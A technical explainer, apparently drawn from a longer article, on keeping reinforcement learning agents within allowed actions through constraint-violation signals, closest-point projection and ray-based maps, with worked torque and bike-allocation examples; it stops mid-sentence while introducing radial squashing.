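# Using constraint-violation signals to keep reinforcement learning agents within allowed actions

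## Action constraints and violation signals

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. At every time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (the joint angles of a robot arm, for instance), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In many applications, some actions are not allowed. For example, a motor can tolerate only so much torque, and a bike-sharing station has a limited number of docks. Action-constrained reinforcement learning studies agents whose every action must respect such limits, both during and after training. Such an agent needs a way to tell whether an action it is about to take breaks a limit, and preferably by how much. A constraint-violation signal (violation signal for short) is any quantity that gives this information.

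### The learner

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action. A stochastic policy maps each state to a probability distribution, and the agent draws its action from that. Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

J = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

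Most work on action constraints uses actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates long-run return, usually as Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The gradient of Q with respect to the action gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the estimated return. A deterministic actor uses the chain rule to update its parameters so that its output moves in that direction. Anything that blocks or flattens this gradient slows the actor's learning, which is why researchers study gradients with respect to actions so closely.

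Four actor-critic algorithms recur in it. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains a deterministic actor in the way just described, using stored experience. TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) refines DDPG, mainly by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) trains a stochastic actor and adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, so that the agent keeps exploring. A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) also trains a stochastic actor, but its critic estimates only how good a state is, and the update makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than that estimate.

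### The feasible set

Standard implementations of these algorithms can already handle box constraints, which give each component of the action its own fixed range. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that programmers usually pass the actor's output through a hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and rescale the result. This method doesn't work when a constraint depends on several components at once, such as a cap on their weighted sum.

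One task in that benchmark serves as a running example. A simulated arm has two joints, and an action is a pair of torques (a1, a2), each in [−1, 1]. The torques must also satisfy a1² + a2² ≤ 0.05. The range limits alone allow a square of side 2, with an area of 4. The extra constraint allows only a disc inside that square, with a radius of √0.05 ≈ 0.2236 and an area of about 0.157, or 3.9% of the square. Shrinking the square until it fits inside the disc would keep every action legal, but the largest such square covers just 64% of the disc, so the agent would lose the other legal actions.

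Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, made the example harder by adding a hole, so that the constraint became 0.04 ≤ a1² + a2² ≤ 0.05. The allowed actions form a thin ring between radius 0.2 and radius 0.2236, which covers about 0.8% of the square. The ring is non-convex, meaning that the straight line between two allowed actions can leave the allowed region. For example, (0.21, 0) and (−0.21, 0) both lie on the ring, but their average, zero torque, does not. There is no obvious engineering reason to forbid an arm to rest; they added the hole to strain methods that rely on optimisation solvers.

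In general, the feasible set C(s) is the set of actions allowed in state s, and a list of inequalities and equalities defines it:

C(s) = { a : g_i(a, s) ≤ 0 for i = 1…m, and h_j(a, s) = 0 for j = 1…n }

The disc needs one inequality, g = a1² + a2² − 0.05 ≤ 0, and the ring needs a second, 0.04 − a1² − a2² ≤ 0. Equality constraints occur in allocation problems. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, include a task in which the agent distributes 90 bikes over three stations that hold up to 40 each. If every bike must be at a station, the three numbers must add up to 90.

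Many feasible sets, unlike the disc and the ring, depend on the state. In Kasaura and colleagues' task with the Hopper, a one-legged robot with three joints, the sum over the joints of max(w_i a_i, 0) may not exceed 10, where w_i is the joint's angular velocity. Full torque on two joints adds nothing to the sum while they are still, but it adds 20 if both are turning at speed 10 in the direction of the torque, which makes the same action infeasible. A feasible set can also depend on the agent's previous action. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) deals with rate limits of the form |a_t − a_{t−1}| ≤ δ for each component. If the last torque was 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the next has to lie between 0.05 and 0.15. To write this as C(s), the state has to include the previous action.

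The learning problem is to maximise J subject to a_t ∈ C(s_t) at every step t. The agent is not given the environment's transition or reward function, but in the standard version of the problem it is given C(s) in advance. Brahmanage and colleagues follow the usual convention that the simulator accepts only feasible actions and shuts down on any other. An untrained actor will hardly ever output a feasible action, so most methods correct its output before it reaches the simulator, most often by projecting it onto the nearest feasible action. The proposed action, which the policy outputs, can therefore differ from the executed action, which reaches the environment.

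All this assumes that C(s) is never empty, as Hung and colleagues state explicitly. That assumption can fail for a moving machine, because an action can be allowed now but leave no allowed action a second later. For example, a car may still be on the road but no longer able to stop before hitting a wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by counting an action as safe only if some policy can keep satisfying the constraints from the next step on. The set of safe actions has to be computed beforehand, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the system.

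### Limits on every step and limits on average

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning solves a different problem, the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. Each step there carries a cost c(s, a) besides its reward, and the policy has to keep the expected total cost within a budget d:

E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

A budget on an episode's total cost does not enforce a limit on each step, even when the budget equals the sum of the step limits. Suppose the cost of a step on the two-joint arm is a1² + a2², and an episode lasts ten steps, with no discounting. If no step may cost more than 0.05, the total cannot exceed 0.5. A policy that plays (0.1, 0) nine times and (0.6, 0.2) once has a total cost of 9 × 0.01 + 0.40 = 0.49, which is within a budget of 0.5, but the cost of its one large step is eight times the per-step limit. If that step is enough to strip a gear,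 the arm is damaged even though the policy stayed within budget.

Setting a separate budget for each step does not fix this if the budget still limits only the expected cost. Suppose the policy plays (0.6, 0.2) with probability 0.1 and (0.1, 0) otherwise, at every step. The expected cost of each step is 0.049, under the limit of 0.05, but on average one step in ten exceeds the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) divides seven common formulations into two groups on this basis. One group bounds expected values, which gives safety only on average. The other requires the constraint to hold with probability 1, and its strictest members require this at every step, as the condition a_t ∈ C(s_t) does. The survey adds that the stricter group's safety usually comes with lower reward.

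Which group fits depends on the harm. For bearing wear or a monthly energy bill, the total matters. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the opposite case of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single mistake can't be undone, or offset by earlier careful releases. They call this kind of limit a state-wise constraint. It applies to the states the agent reaches at each step, so designers have to translate it into a limit on actions before it can define a C(s).

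A constrained MDP can also express per-step limits. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on a safe-learning method of that name, describes a conversion that assigns a cost of 1 to each step that breaks the limit and 0 to every other step, removes discounting, and sets the budget to zero. The policy with nine gentle steps and one violent one then has a total cost of 1 and fails. So the difference lies more in what the algorithms achieve, and when, than in what the formalism can express. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for cumulative costs typically aim to meet the budget after training has converged and only encourage safety before then.

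The way violations are totaled during learning can also hide them. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which episodes under budget cancel episodes over it, from hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. If episodes alternate between 0.2 over and 0.2 under, the soft violation after a thousand episodes is zero, while the hard violation is 100 and still growing. The paper states that its guarantees, which concern cumulative violation, do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

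Hung and colleagues tested a constrained-MDP method on per-step constraints. They added a projection step to FOCOPS, a well-known algorithm for long-term costs, and measured what share of the actions sampled from the trained policy was feasible before any correction. On a Hopper task the share was 0.22, against 0.99 for their own method; on a version of the two-joint arm it was 0.87 against 0.98. Hung and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and on HalfCheetah (0.59 against 0.78) the results varied enough between runs to make the gap doubtful. Still, FOCOPS had the lower share in all eight environments, as one would expect from an algorithm built to control totals.

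### Four forms of the signal

Suppose the actor proposes the action (0.6, 0.3) under the disc constraint. The sum of squares is 0.45, far above the limit of 0.05. There are several ways to signal this violation to the learner, and they differ considerably in the resources they require and in what the learner can do with the signal.

The crudest violation signal is a yes/no flag. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) writes it as an indicator function that equals 1 for a feasible action and 0 for any other, so (0.6, 0.3) gets a 0. The flag requires only a feasibility test, which can be a black box. Hung and colleagues rely on such a test, so they can leave the shape of C(s) open. However, the flag has no useful gradient. Moving from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.25) brings the action closer to the disc, but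 the flag is 0 at both points, as it is for an action just outside the disc.

Brahmanage and colleagues use a graded signal, the violation magnitude:

CV(a, s) = Σ_i max(g_i(a, s), 0) + Σ_j max(|h_j(a, s)| − ε, 0)

Each inequality contributes the amount by which the action violates it, or zero if the action satisfies it. Each equality contributes its error beyond a small margin ε. Without this margin, almost every action would count as a violation, because a policy that samples continuous values almost never satisfies an equality exactly. With the margin, CV is zero on a slightly wider set than the feasible set. For the action (0.6, 0.3) and the disc constraint, CV = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The gradient there is (2a1, 2a2) = (1.2, 0.6), which points directly away from the centre, so a step against it moves the action closer to the disc.

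The number 0.40 has no absolute meaning, however. Multiplying both sides of the constraint by 100 leaves the disc unchanged but raises CV to 40. When several constraints use different units, such as torque and power, the sum depends on how each constraint is scaled. The gradient also doesn't help everywhere. On the ring, zero torque is infeasible with CV = 0.04, but the gradient there is zero because every direction out of the hole is equally good.

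A third signal is the distance from the proposed action to the nearest feasible one. It avoids the scaling problem because it is a length in action space, however the constraint is written. For (0.6, 0.3), the nearest point of the disc is (0.2, 0.1), and the distance is 0.447. The distance also grows differently from CV. The action (0.4, 0.2) is half as far from the disc, at 0.224, but its CV is 0.15, well under half of the 0.40 for (0.6, 0.3). Kasaura and colleagues take square roots before subtracting when they penalise violations of constraints like this one, which makes their penalty equal to the distance on the disc. Computing the distance means solving an optimisation problem for every infeasible proposal. On a disc this only requires rescaling a vector, but most other sets need a solver. In the middle of the ring's hole, the distance is 0.2, but every point of the inner circle is equally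 near, so the solver has to pick one arbitrarily.

All three of these forms are available before the agent acts. The fourth form is a cost that the agent observes after acting, such as a sensor reading that shows the arm has touched a wall. Its main advantage is that it requires no formula for the constraint, since nobody has one for many real limits. But the agent has to execute the action to observe the cost, and the action may already have caused damage. The observed cost also has no gradient with respect to the action unless the designer first fits a model that predicts the cost from state and action.

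| Violation signal | Value for (0.6, 0.3) on the disc | Formula for the constraint | Gradient with respect to the action | Execution of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | infeasible | not needed; a test is enough | none | not needed |
| Violation magnitude CV | 0.40 | needed | yes, outside the feasible set, if g and h are differentiable | not needed |
| Distance to the nearest feasible action | 0.447 | needed, usually with a solver | yes, outside the feasible set, where the nearest action is unique | not needed |
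| Cost observed after acting | whatever the environment returns | not needed | none without a fitted model | needed |

### Counting violations

The term "constraint violation rate" is ambiguous when a correction step sits between the actor and the environment. The proposal violation rate is the share of proposed actions that are infeasible. The execution violation rate is the share of executed actions, or of episodes, that break the real constraint. If the actor proposes (0.6, 0.3) at every step and a projection changes it to (0.2, 0.1), the proposal rate is 100% and the execution rate is 0%. The proposal rate measures how often the correction has to run, and so how much computing time it uses, but it does not measure harm.

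An actor that picked torques uniformly at random from the square would have a proposal violation rate of 96.1% on the disc and 99.2% on the ring. Brahmanage and colleagues recorded a rate of 98.15% on the ring, over the whole of training, for DPre+, a DDPG-family method that combines projection with a penalty. By this measure, DPre+ did barely better than random guessing, although projection kept its infeasible torques from reaching the simulator.

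Under the same heading in the same table, Brahmanage and colleagues report a different measure for four tasks in which the limits apply to states and the agent has only an approximate formula for the allowed actions. This measure is the percentage of episodes that ended because the agent violated the constraint even after projection. Their own method scores 12.06% on one of these tasks, in which the agent steers a spaceship down a corridor without touching the walls. That figure is an execution violation rate, and it is more worrying than the 98.15%, although it is only about an eighth of the size.

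The unit of counting matters about as much. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as violating if any step breaks a constraint. If an agent errs independently on one step in a thousand and an episode lasts a thousand steps, its violation rate is 0.1% per step but 63% per episode. The timing of the measurement matters too. Hung and colleagues report a "valid action rate", the complement of the proposal violation rate, and measure it at test time by sampling a hundred actions from the policy at each step. The 98.15% for DPre+, however, includes early training, when the policy is still poor. Brahmanage and colleagues report 65.70% for the trained DPre+ policy on the ring.

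Neither rate measures how large a violation is. On the disc, the torques (0.224, 0) exceed the limit by less than 0.0002 and (1, 1) by 1.95, but each counts as one violation. Brahmanage and colleagues therefore also plot the average violation magnitude. They find that the infeasible actions their method proposes tend to be at least as close to the feasible set as those of competing methods.

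## Projecting actions onto the allowed set

Most methods for action-constrained reinforcement learning use closest-point projection at some point, replacing an infeasible proposed action with the nearest feasible one. If the formula for C(s) is right and the solver solves the projection correctly, the execution violation rate is zero from the first step of training, however bad the policy is. But projection makes learning harder because it maps many different proposals to the same executed action, and the actor loses part of the gradient it learns from.

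### The nearest feasible action as an optimisation problem

For a proposed action a in state s, the projection is

P_s(a) = the x in C(s) that minimises ½‖x − a‖²

Projection leaves a feasible action unchanged, because the action is its own nearest point. Like the disc, a box doesn't require a solver. Clipping each component of the action to its range gives the nearest point in the box. For most other shapes, the amount of computation the solver requires depends mainly on the form of the constraints.

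If every constraint is linear, the problem has a quadratic objective and is called a quadratic program. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) writes the projection in the standard form that solvers expect. Expanding the square gives ½xᵀx − aᵀx + ½aᵀa, and the last term can be dropped because it does not depend on x. The solver then minimises ½xᵀx − aᵀx subject to Gx ≤ h and Ax = b, where the rows of G and A hold the coefficients of the inequalities and equalities.

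The bike-sharing task shows why projection requires a solver rather than clipping. Suppose the actor proposes (50, 32, 24) bikes for three stations that can hold at most 40 each and must hold 90 in total. Clipping the first station to 40 leaves 96 bikes, and removing two from each station gives (38, 30, 22). This allocation is feasible and lies 12.3 from the proposal, but the nearest feasible allocation is (40, 29, 21), at a distance of 10.9. To find it, the solver has to determine which limits bind, in this case the first station's capacity, while distributing the remaining bikes.

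Some constraints that don't look linear can be rewritten as linear inequalities. The Hopper limit requires the sum of max(w_i a_i, 0) over three joints to be at most 10. This is equivalent to requiring the sum of w_i a_i over every nonempty group of those joints to be at most 10. There are seven such groups, so seven linear inequalities replace the limit. The disc constraint is truly quadratic, so projecting onto it is a more general convex program, though still an easy one.

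### What a solver call costs

Pham and colleagues used an interior-point method, which approaches the solution by solving a sequence of linear systems. Their problems typically converged in about 5 iterations, but they fixed the number at 10 because all the problems in a parallel batch have to run for the same number of iterations. With 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints, the layer raised the time per simulation step from 60 to 64 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that receives a command every 100 milliseconds.

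Training can take much more computation than acting. An agent needs only one projection per step to act. But Kasaura and colleagues point out that if the projection is part of the policy network, as in the methods described below, each update of the actor requires a projection and its derivative for every state in the batch. The critic's learning target also needs a projected next action for every sample, so a batch of 256 means about 512 projections per round of updates. When Markgraf and colleagues timed TD3, projection inside the policy took 3.6 to 12.3 times as long as projection in the environment.

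The low figure came from a navigation task in which the solver only has to place a point inside a known set of safe actions. The high ones came from tasks where the limits apply to states, so the solver must check that every state the action could lead to, given some bounded disturbance, lies inside a safe set. Markgraf and colleagues represent the reachable states and the safe set as zonotopes, which are convex polytopes symmetric about a centre. Deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the sets grow. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact test with a linear condition that guarantees containment, which keeps the projection a quadratic program. Both papers use this condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, so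 the solver may reject some safe actions.

### Why non-convex sets are hard

If a closed feasible set is convex, it has exactly one point nearest the proposed action, and a solver that can't improve its answer locally has found that point. Neither is guaranteed when the set is non-convex. Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead, so that steering commands between −0.3 and 0.3 would hit it, and the actor proposes 0.1. The nearest feasible command is 0.3, but −0.3 is closer to the proposal than any other feasible command around it. A solver that starts its search on the left will therefore stop at −0.3, which is safe but isn't the projection. Walter and colleagues note that general optimisation problems are NP-hard, but that solvers can handle a large family of convex ones in polynomial time.

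Projection can hinder learning even when the solver is perfect. On the ring, whose hole has a radius of 0.2, the proposal (0.01, 0) projects to (0.2, 0), and (−0.01, 0) projects to (−0.2, 0). A change of 0.02 in the proposal reverses the executed torque. No gradient captures this jump, so an actor whose proposals stay near zero gets no usable information about which side is better.

The usual response is to project onto a convex set that fits inside the real one. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity throughout and call the assumption mild, because engineers often construct safe sets to be convex. It is mild for many sets, but not for the ring. The largest convex region that fits inside the ring is the sliver between the outer circle and a straight line touching the inner one. This sliver contains about 10% of the ring's area, and every torque in it points within 27 degrees of a single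 direction, so an agent restricted to it could not push the arm back the other way.

### From OptLayer to PROF

Pham and colleagues wanted to train a real six-joint robot arm without letting it hit anything. An action was the change in each joint's angle over one time step, and most of the limits were linear in it. For instance, a joint at 170 degrees with a stop at 175 may move by at most 5 degrees. To prevent collisions, they limited how fast the arm could approach an obstacle. Once the gap d between a link and an obstacle falls below a chosen influence distance d_M, the gap's rate of change must be at least −ξ(d − d_m)/(d_M − d_m), where d_m is a security distance and ξ sets the scale. If ξ is 0.4 metres per second, d_m is 5 cm and d_M is 25 cm, a gap of 15 cm may close at 0.2 metres per second at most, or 2 cm in a step of a tenth of a second. That speed is linear in the joint movements,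 so the state-wise constraint for each obstacle becomes one linear inequality on the action.

In simulation, the arm never collided with anything while the layer was in place. Without the layer, it learned to reach its targets but did not reliably learn to avoid the obstacle. In a test on the physical robot, the arm trained for six hours without touching the obstacle, which was a cake.

Each corrected step produces two actions, the network's proposal and the layer's correction, and Pham and colleagues compared ways of learning from them. When they updated the network with only its own proposals, treating the layer as part of the environment, it learned about as fast as the unconstrained agent. When they used only the corrected actions, it failed to learn to reach. They suspect that the corrected actions were at first too far from the proposals to represent the policy. Their algorithm, TRPO,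 raises or lowers the probability of the actions it is given, on the assumption that the current policy produced them. The version that learned fastest used both actions, with a penalty for violations.

OptLayer was differentiable, but Pham and colleagues presented training through it mainly as a future possibility. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) made such training central to their method, PROF, in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*. The last layer of a PROF policy projects actions onto a convex set, and the training algorithm sends gradients back through that layer.

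They built the convex set from an approximate model of the system. In one experiment, the agent set the temperature of the water that heats a building, and rooms had to stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C while people were in them. The policy proposed a three-hour plan of twelve water temperatures, and the layer moved this plan to the nearest one that a linear model predicted would keep the rooms in range. The agent then executed the first temperature and planned again. As a result, it heated the building before people arrived in the morning, which the controller it had first learned to imitate did not do. On some very cold mornings the rooms were still too cold, because three hours of full heating weren't enough. In those cases no plan was feasible, so C(s) was empty and projection could not help.

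Projection also guarantees only that the model's predictions satisfy the constraints, so model error can still cause violations. In a second experiment, on voltage limits in a power grid, Chen and colleagues used a linear model with a known error bound. They shrank the allowed set by that bound and recorded no violations in 604,800 one-second steps, starting from a randomly initialised neural network.

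To test whether the gradients through the layer were useful, they also trained a version of the heating agent that projected its actions but ignored the layer when it updated the policy. PROF's heating demand was about 8% lower than this version's (33,271 against 36,068, averaged over five runs). The reported spreads for the two averages overlap, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### What happens to the gradient

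A differentiable optimisation layer is a network layer whose output is the solution of an optimisation problem, and whose derivative is available for training. With such a layer, a deterministic actor with output μ(s) and parameters θ gets its update from three factors:

∂Q/∂a at the executed action × ∂P/∂a at the proposed action × ∂μ/∂θ

The middle factor is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that gives the change in the executed action for a small change in the proposed one. The layer computes this matrix by differentiating the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at the solution, so it does not have to retrace the solver's iterations.

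A single linear limit shows how this works. Let the limit be nᵀx ≤ b, where n is a vector of length 1 pointing out of the feasible set, and let a lie beyond it. Two equations hold at the solution:

x − a + λn = 0 and nᵀx = b

The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit corrects the proposal. Here it equals the distance from the proposal to the set, so the solver produces a violation signal as a by-product. If the proposal a changes by da, differentiating the equations gives dx = da − n dλ and nᵀdx = 0, which together give dx = (I − nnᵀ)da. The executed action x therefore changes only with the part of da that runs along the edge of the set, not with the part that points towards or away from the edge.

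The disc has a curved edge, which adds a scaling factor. For |a| > r, with r = 0.2236 and â the unit vector along a,

P(a) = r a/|a| and ∂P/∂a = (r/|a|)(I − ââᵀ)

The proposals (0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0) both project to (0.2236, 0). Suppose the critic's gradient there is (−1, 1), so that less torque on the first joint and more on the second would raise the return. The projection's Jacobian at (0.6, 0) is diagonal, with entries 0 and 0.373, so the actor receives the gradient (0, 0.373) and loses the signal to reduce torque on the first joint. If the critic's gradient were (−1, 0), the actor would receive a gradient of zero.

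The problem is worse at corners. If two torques must each lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the proposals (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3) both project to the corner (0.2, 0.2). Small changes to either proposal don't affect the executed action, so the projection's entire Jacobian is zero at both points.

| Feasible set | Proposed action | Executed action | What is left of a critic gradient of (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
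| Disc | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (−1, 1) |
| Disc | (0.3, 0) | (0.2236, 0) | (0, 0.745) |
| Disc | (0.6, 0) | (0.2236, 0) | (0, 0.373) |
| Square | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| Square | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Square | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |

This loss is called the zero-gradient problem. Walter and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, it occurs for all zonotopes, which include the square. The Jacobian has full rank for a safe action but not for an unsafe one, so an unsafe action always loses at least one direction of the gradient. If an actor picked torques at random from −1 to 1, 64% of its proposals would lose the whole gradient on this square, 32% would lose one component, and 4% would keep everything.

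How much this matters depends on where the best action lies. Chen and colleagues drew the gradients for two cases. If the best action is infeasible, the best feasible one lies on the boundary, and the remaining gradient runs along the boundary towards it. They consider this the common case in practice. A heating system, for example, would save the most energy by staying off, but the comfort limit prevents this. If the best action is inside the set, the gradients still never point inwards. Suppose the best torque on the disc is (0.1, 0) and the actor proposes (0.6, 0). The arm executes (0.2236, 0), more than twice the torque it needs, and the gradient does not move the actor's proposal towards a smaller torque.

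However, the reassuring case relies on a smooth boundary. On the square, an actor that proposes (0.6, 0.5) is stuck at the corner (0.2, 0.2) even if the best feasible action is (0.2, −0.1), which is also on the boundary. Linear constraints produce corners like this, and both OptLayer and PROF's heating controller use them.

An actor whose gradient vanishes in one state can still change the action it proposes there. The same network weights serve all states, so an update driven by feasible proposals elsewhere can shift this one too. Kasaura and colleagues describe the immediate effect of the vanished gradient as a wasted sample, so if most of a batch is infeasible, most of it may be wasted.

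Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add a loss that penalizes the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Other methods avoid the Jacobian of the closest-point projection by moving proposals along rays towards an interior point or by using Frank-Wolfe updates.

### Two places to put the projection

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, warn that adding the projection to an ordinary agent after training does not guarantee an optimal policy. On the disc, for example, suppose the value of an action is −(a1 − 0.6)² − 10(a2 − 0.3)², which penalises squared errors on the second joint ten times as heavily. The best action without constraints is (0.6, 0.3), and its projection is (0.2, 0.1), with a value of −0.56. But the best feasible action is (0.1, 0.2), with a value of −0.35. The two actions differ because the projection minimises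 a distance that weights both joints equally, while the reward gives more weight to the second.

So the agent has to learn with the projection in place. Markgraf and colleagues give a detailed comparison of the two ways to do this. In both, the policy proposes an action, the projection corrects it, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. They differ in whether the projection is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment.

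When the projection is part of the environment, the agent's action is the one it proposes, before projection. The critic learns the value of these proposals, including infeasible ones, and must learn the projection's effect from experience. The learning algorithm needs no changes, and the solver runs only when the agent acts. When the projection is part of the policy, the agent's action is the projected one, which is then executed. The critic learns values only for feasible actions, and the actor's update uses the Jacobian of the projection.

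Kasaura and colleagues describe a baseline from earlier work that trains the critic on executed actions but updates the actor as if there were no projection. This mismatch causes trouble because the actor update uses the critic's gradient at proposals outside the disc, such as (0.6, 0.3), although the critic was trained only on actions within it.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two consistent arrangements have the same optimal value function, so the best achievable return from any state is the same in both. This holds because a given policy produces the same states and rewards wherever one draws the line between agent and environment, and any policy over feasible actions is available in both arrangements, since an agent can always propose the feasible action itself. But the theorem compares only the best policies, which actor-critic methods with continuous actions rarely find. Markgraf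 and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem offers limited practical guidance.

### Stochastic policies with a state-value critic

For one family of algorithms, the choice of placement makes no difference even during learning. A2C, with its stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only V(s), the value of a state, belongs to it. After each step the algorithm computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state, and it combines these errors over several steps into an estimate of how much better than expected the action was. The update multiplies that estimate by the gradient of the log-probability of the action.

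Neither r nor V takes the proposed action as an input, so the estimate is the same in both arrangements. With projection in the policy, the log-probability should be that of the executed action. On the disc, however, projection moves all the probability outside the circle onto the circle itself, which has no area, so the executed action has no ordinary probability density there. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed that using the log-probability of the proposed action instead does not bias the gradient. This substitution makes the two updates identical. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that two agents with the same starting parameters and settings will go through the same sequence of parameters and end with the same policy.

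The result doesn't cover algorithms whose critic takes the action as an input, such as DDPG and TD3, and Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO and SAC out of their analysis. It also doesn't cover PROF's heating agent, which projects the mean of its action distribution inside the policy, samples around the projected mean, and then projects the sample.

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

For deterministic policies the two arrangements do differ, and the cause is action aliasing, the mapping of many infeasible actions to one feasible action. Markgraf and colleagues state it as a lemma about convex sets. At a point b on the boundary of C(s), the normal cone is the set of directions that point straight out of the set:

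N(b) = { n : nᵀ(c − b) ≤ 0 for every c in C(s) }

Every infeasible action of the form b + ζn, with n in the normal cone N(b) and ζ > 0, projects to b, so it leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states as b. On the disc, the normal cone at each boundary point is a single ray. At the corner (0.2, 0.2) of the square, it is a quadrant, which is why (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3) both project to that corner.

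With projection in the environment, this has a direct consequence for the critic. If all these proposals have the same outcomes, they have the same value:

Q(s, b + ζn) = Q(s, b)

Outside the feasible set, the true value function is constant along every outward direction, so its gradient has no component that would move the proposed action back in. Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic.

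The problem is closely related to the loss of gradient that occurs when the projection is in the policy. When the projection is in the environment, the true value of a proposal a is Q(s, P(a)), where Q is the value of the executed action. By the chain rule, the gradient of this value with respect to a is the gradient of Q at the executed action times the Jacobian of P. The same product appears when the projection is in the policy, so if both critics were perfect, both actors would receive the same gradient, with the same part missing.

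The arrangements behave differently when the critic is a neural network fitted to limited data, as real critics are. In the disc example, the best torque is (0.1, 0), and we can give a torque a1 along the first axis the value −(a1 − 0.1)². As the proposed a1 grows past 0.1, the proposal's true value falls until a1 = 0.2236 and stays at −0.015 from there on. A network that fits this curve will tend to round off the kink, so its estimate may still be falling at 0.25 or 0.3. That slope is an error, but it pushes the proposal back towards the disc. When the projection is in the policy, critic errors can't have this effect, because the layer multiplies the exact Jacobian into every update and so makes the outward component zero.

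This softening depends on luck, because nothing guarantees that the fitted slope has the right sign, and far from the boundary there is no kink to round off. An illustration by Markgraf and colleagues suggests that flat-lining can hinder learning even when the critic is imperfect, although they write that it does so only if the critic is perfect. They fitted an approximate critic network for a single state of a simulated quadrotor and let a deterministic action follow its gradient for 50 steps. Without projection, the action reached the safe optimum. With projection in the environment, it stopped outside the safe set, at a point whose projection was not the optimum. With projection in the policy, it made no progress outward or inward, and in a similar illustration with a navigation task, it got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

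Full training runs fit the weaker claim that an imperfect critic helps somewhat. When Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 without any remedy for aliasing, projection in the environment gave clearly better returns than projection in the policy in three of four tasks, and several runs with projection in the policy failed to converge. Walter and colleagues train with differentiable simulators, which leave less room for helpful errors because the reward gradient comes from the simulator's equations and passes through the projection's Jacobian. They note that the optimisation stays stuck indefinitely if that gradient points straight along the projection direction.

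## Other ways to map actions into the allowed set

Kasaura and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to adjust its proposals to whatever correction follows, so other maps into the feasible set C(s) may work as well as choosing the nearest feasible action. Most alternatives move the proposal along a straight line towards a fixed point inside the set. Clipping along that line recovers part of the gradient that closest-point projection loses. Smoother maps recover all of it in principle, but they also change actions that were already feasible.

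### Clipping along a ray

α-projection uses an interior point c of the feasible set, called the centre. It leaves feasible actions unchanged and moves an infeasible one straight towards c until it reaches the set:

P(a) = c + α(a − c), where α is the largest number in [0, 1] that puts this point in C(s)

For linear limits n_iᵀx ≤ b_i, finding α takes no solver once c is known. The line from c to a crosses limit i after a fraction (b_i − n_iᵀc) / n_iᵀ(a − c) of its length. α is the smallest such fraction among the limits that the line approaches, capped at 1.

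If both torques must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 and c is at the origin, the proposal (0.6, 0.5) gives an α of 0.2/0.6, so the arm executes (0.2, 0.167). For (0.9, 0.3), it executes (0.2, 0.067). Closest-point projection maps both proposals to the corner (0.2, 0.2). With α-projection, the actor can move the executed action along the edge by changing the direction of its proposal. At (0.6, 0.5), a critic gradient of (−1, 1) with respect to the executed action becomes (−0.278, 0.333) with respect to the proposal, whereas under closest-point projection it becomes zero.

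The recovery is only partial. If the limit nᵀx ≤ b stops the ray, the Jacobian is

α(I − (a − c)nᵀ / nᵀ(a − c))

Multiplying this matrix by a − c gives zero, so all infeasible proposals on the same ray from c still lead to the same executed action. On the disc, with c at its centre, α-projection and closest-point projection are the same map, so the whole radial gradient is still missing.

### Squashing the whole ray

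Kasaura and colleagues propose radial squashing, which compresses each ray until all of it fits inside the set. If b is the point where the ray from c through a meets the boundary, the map is

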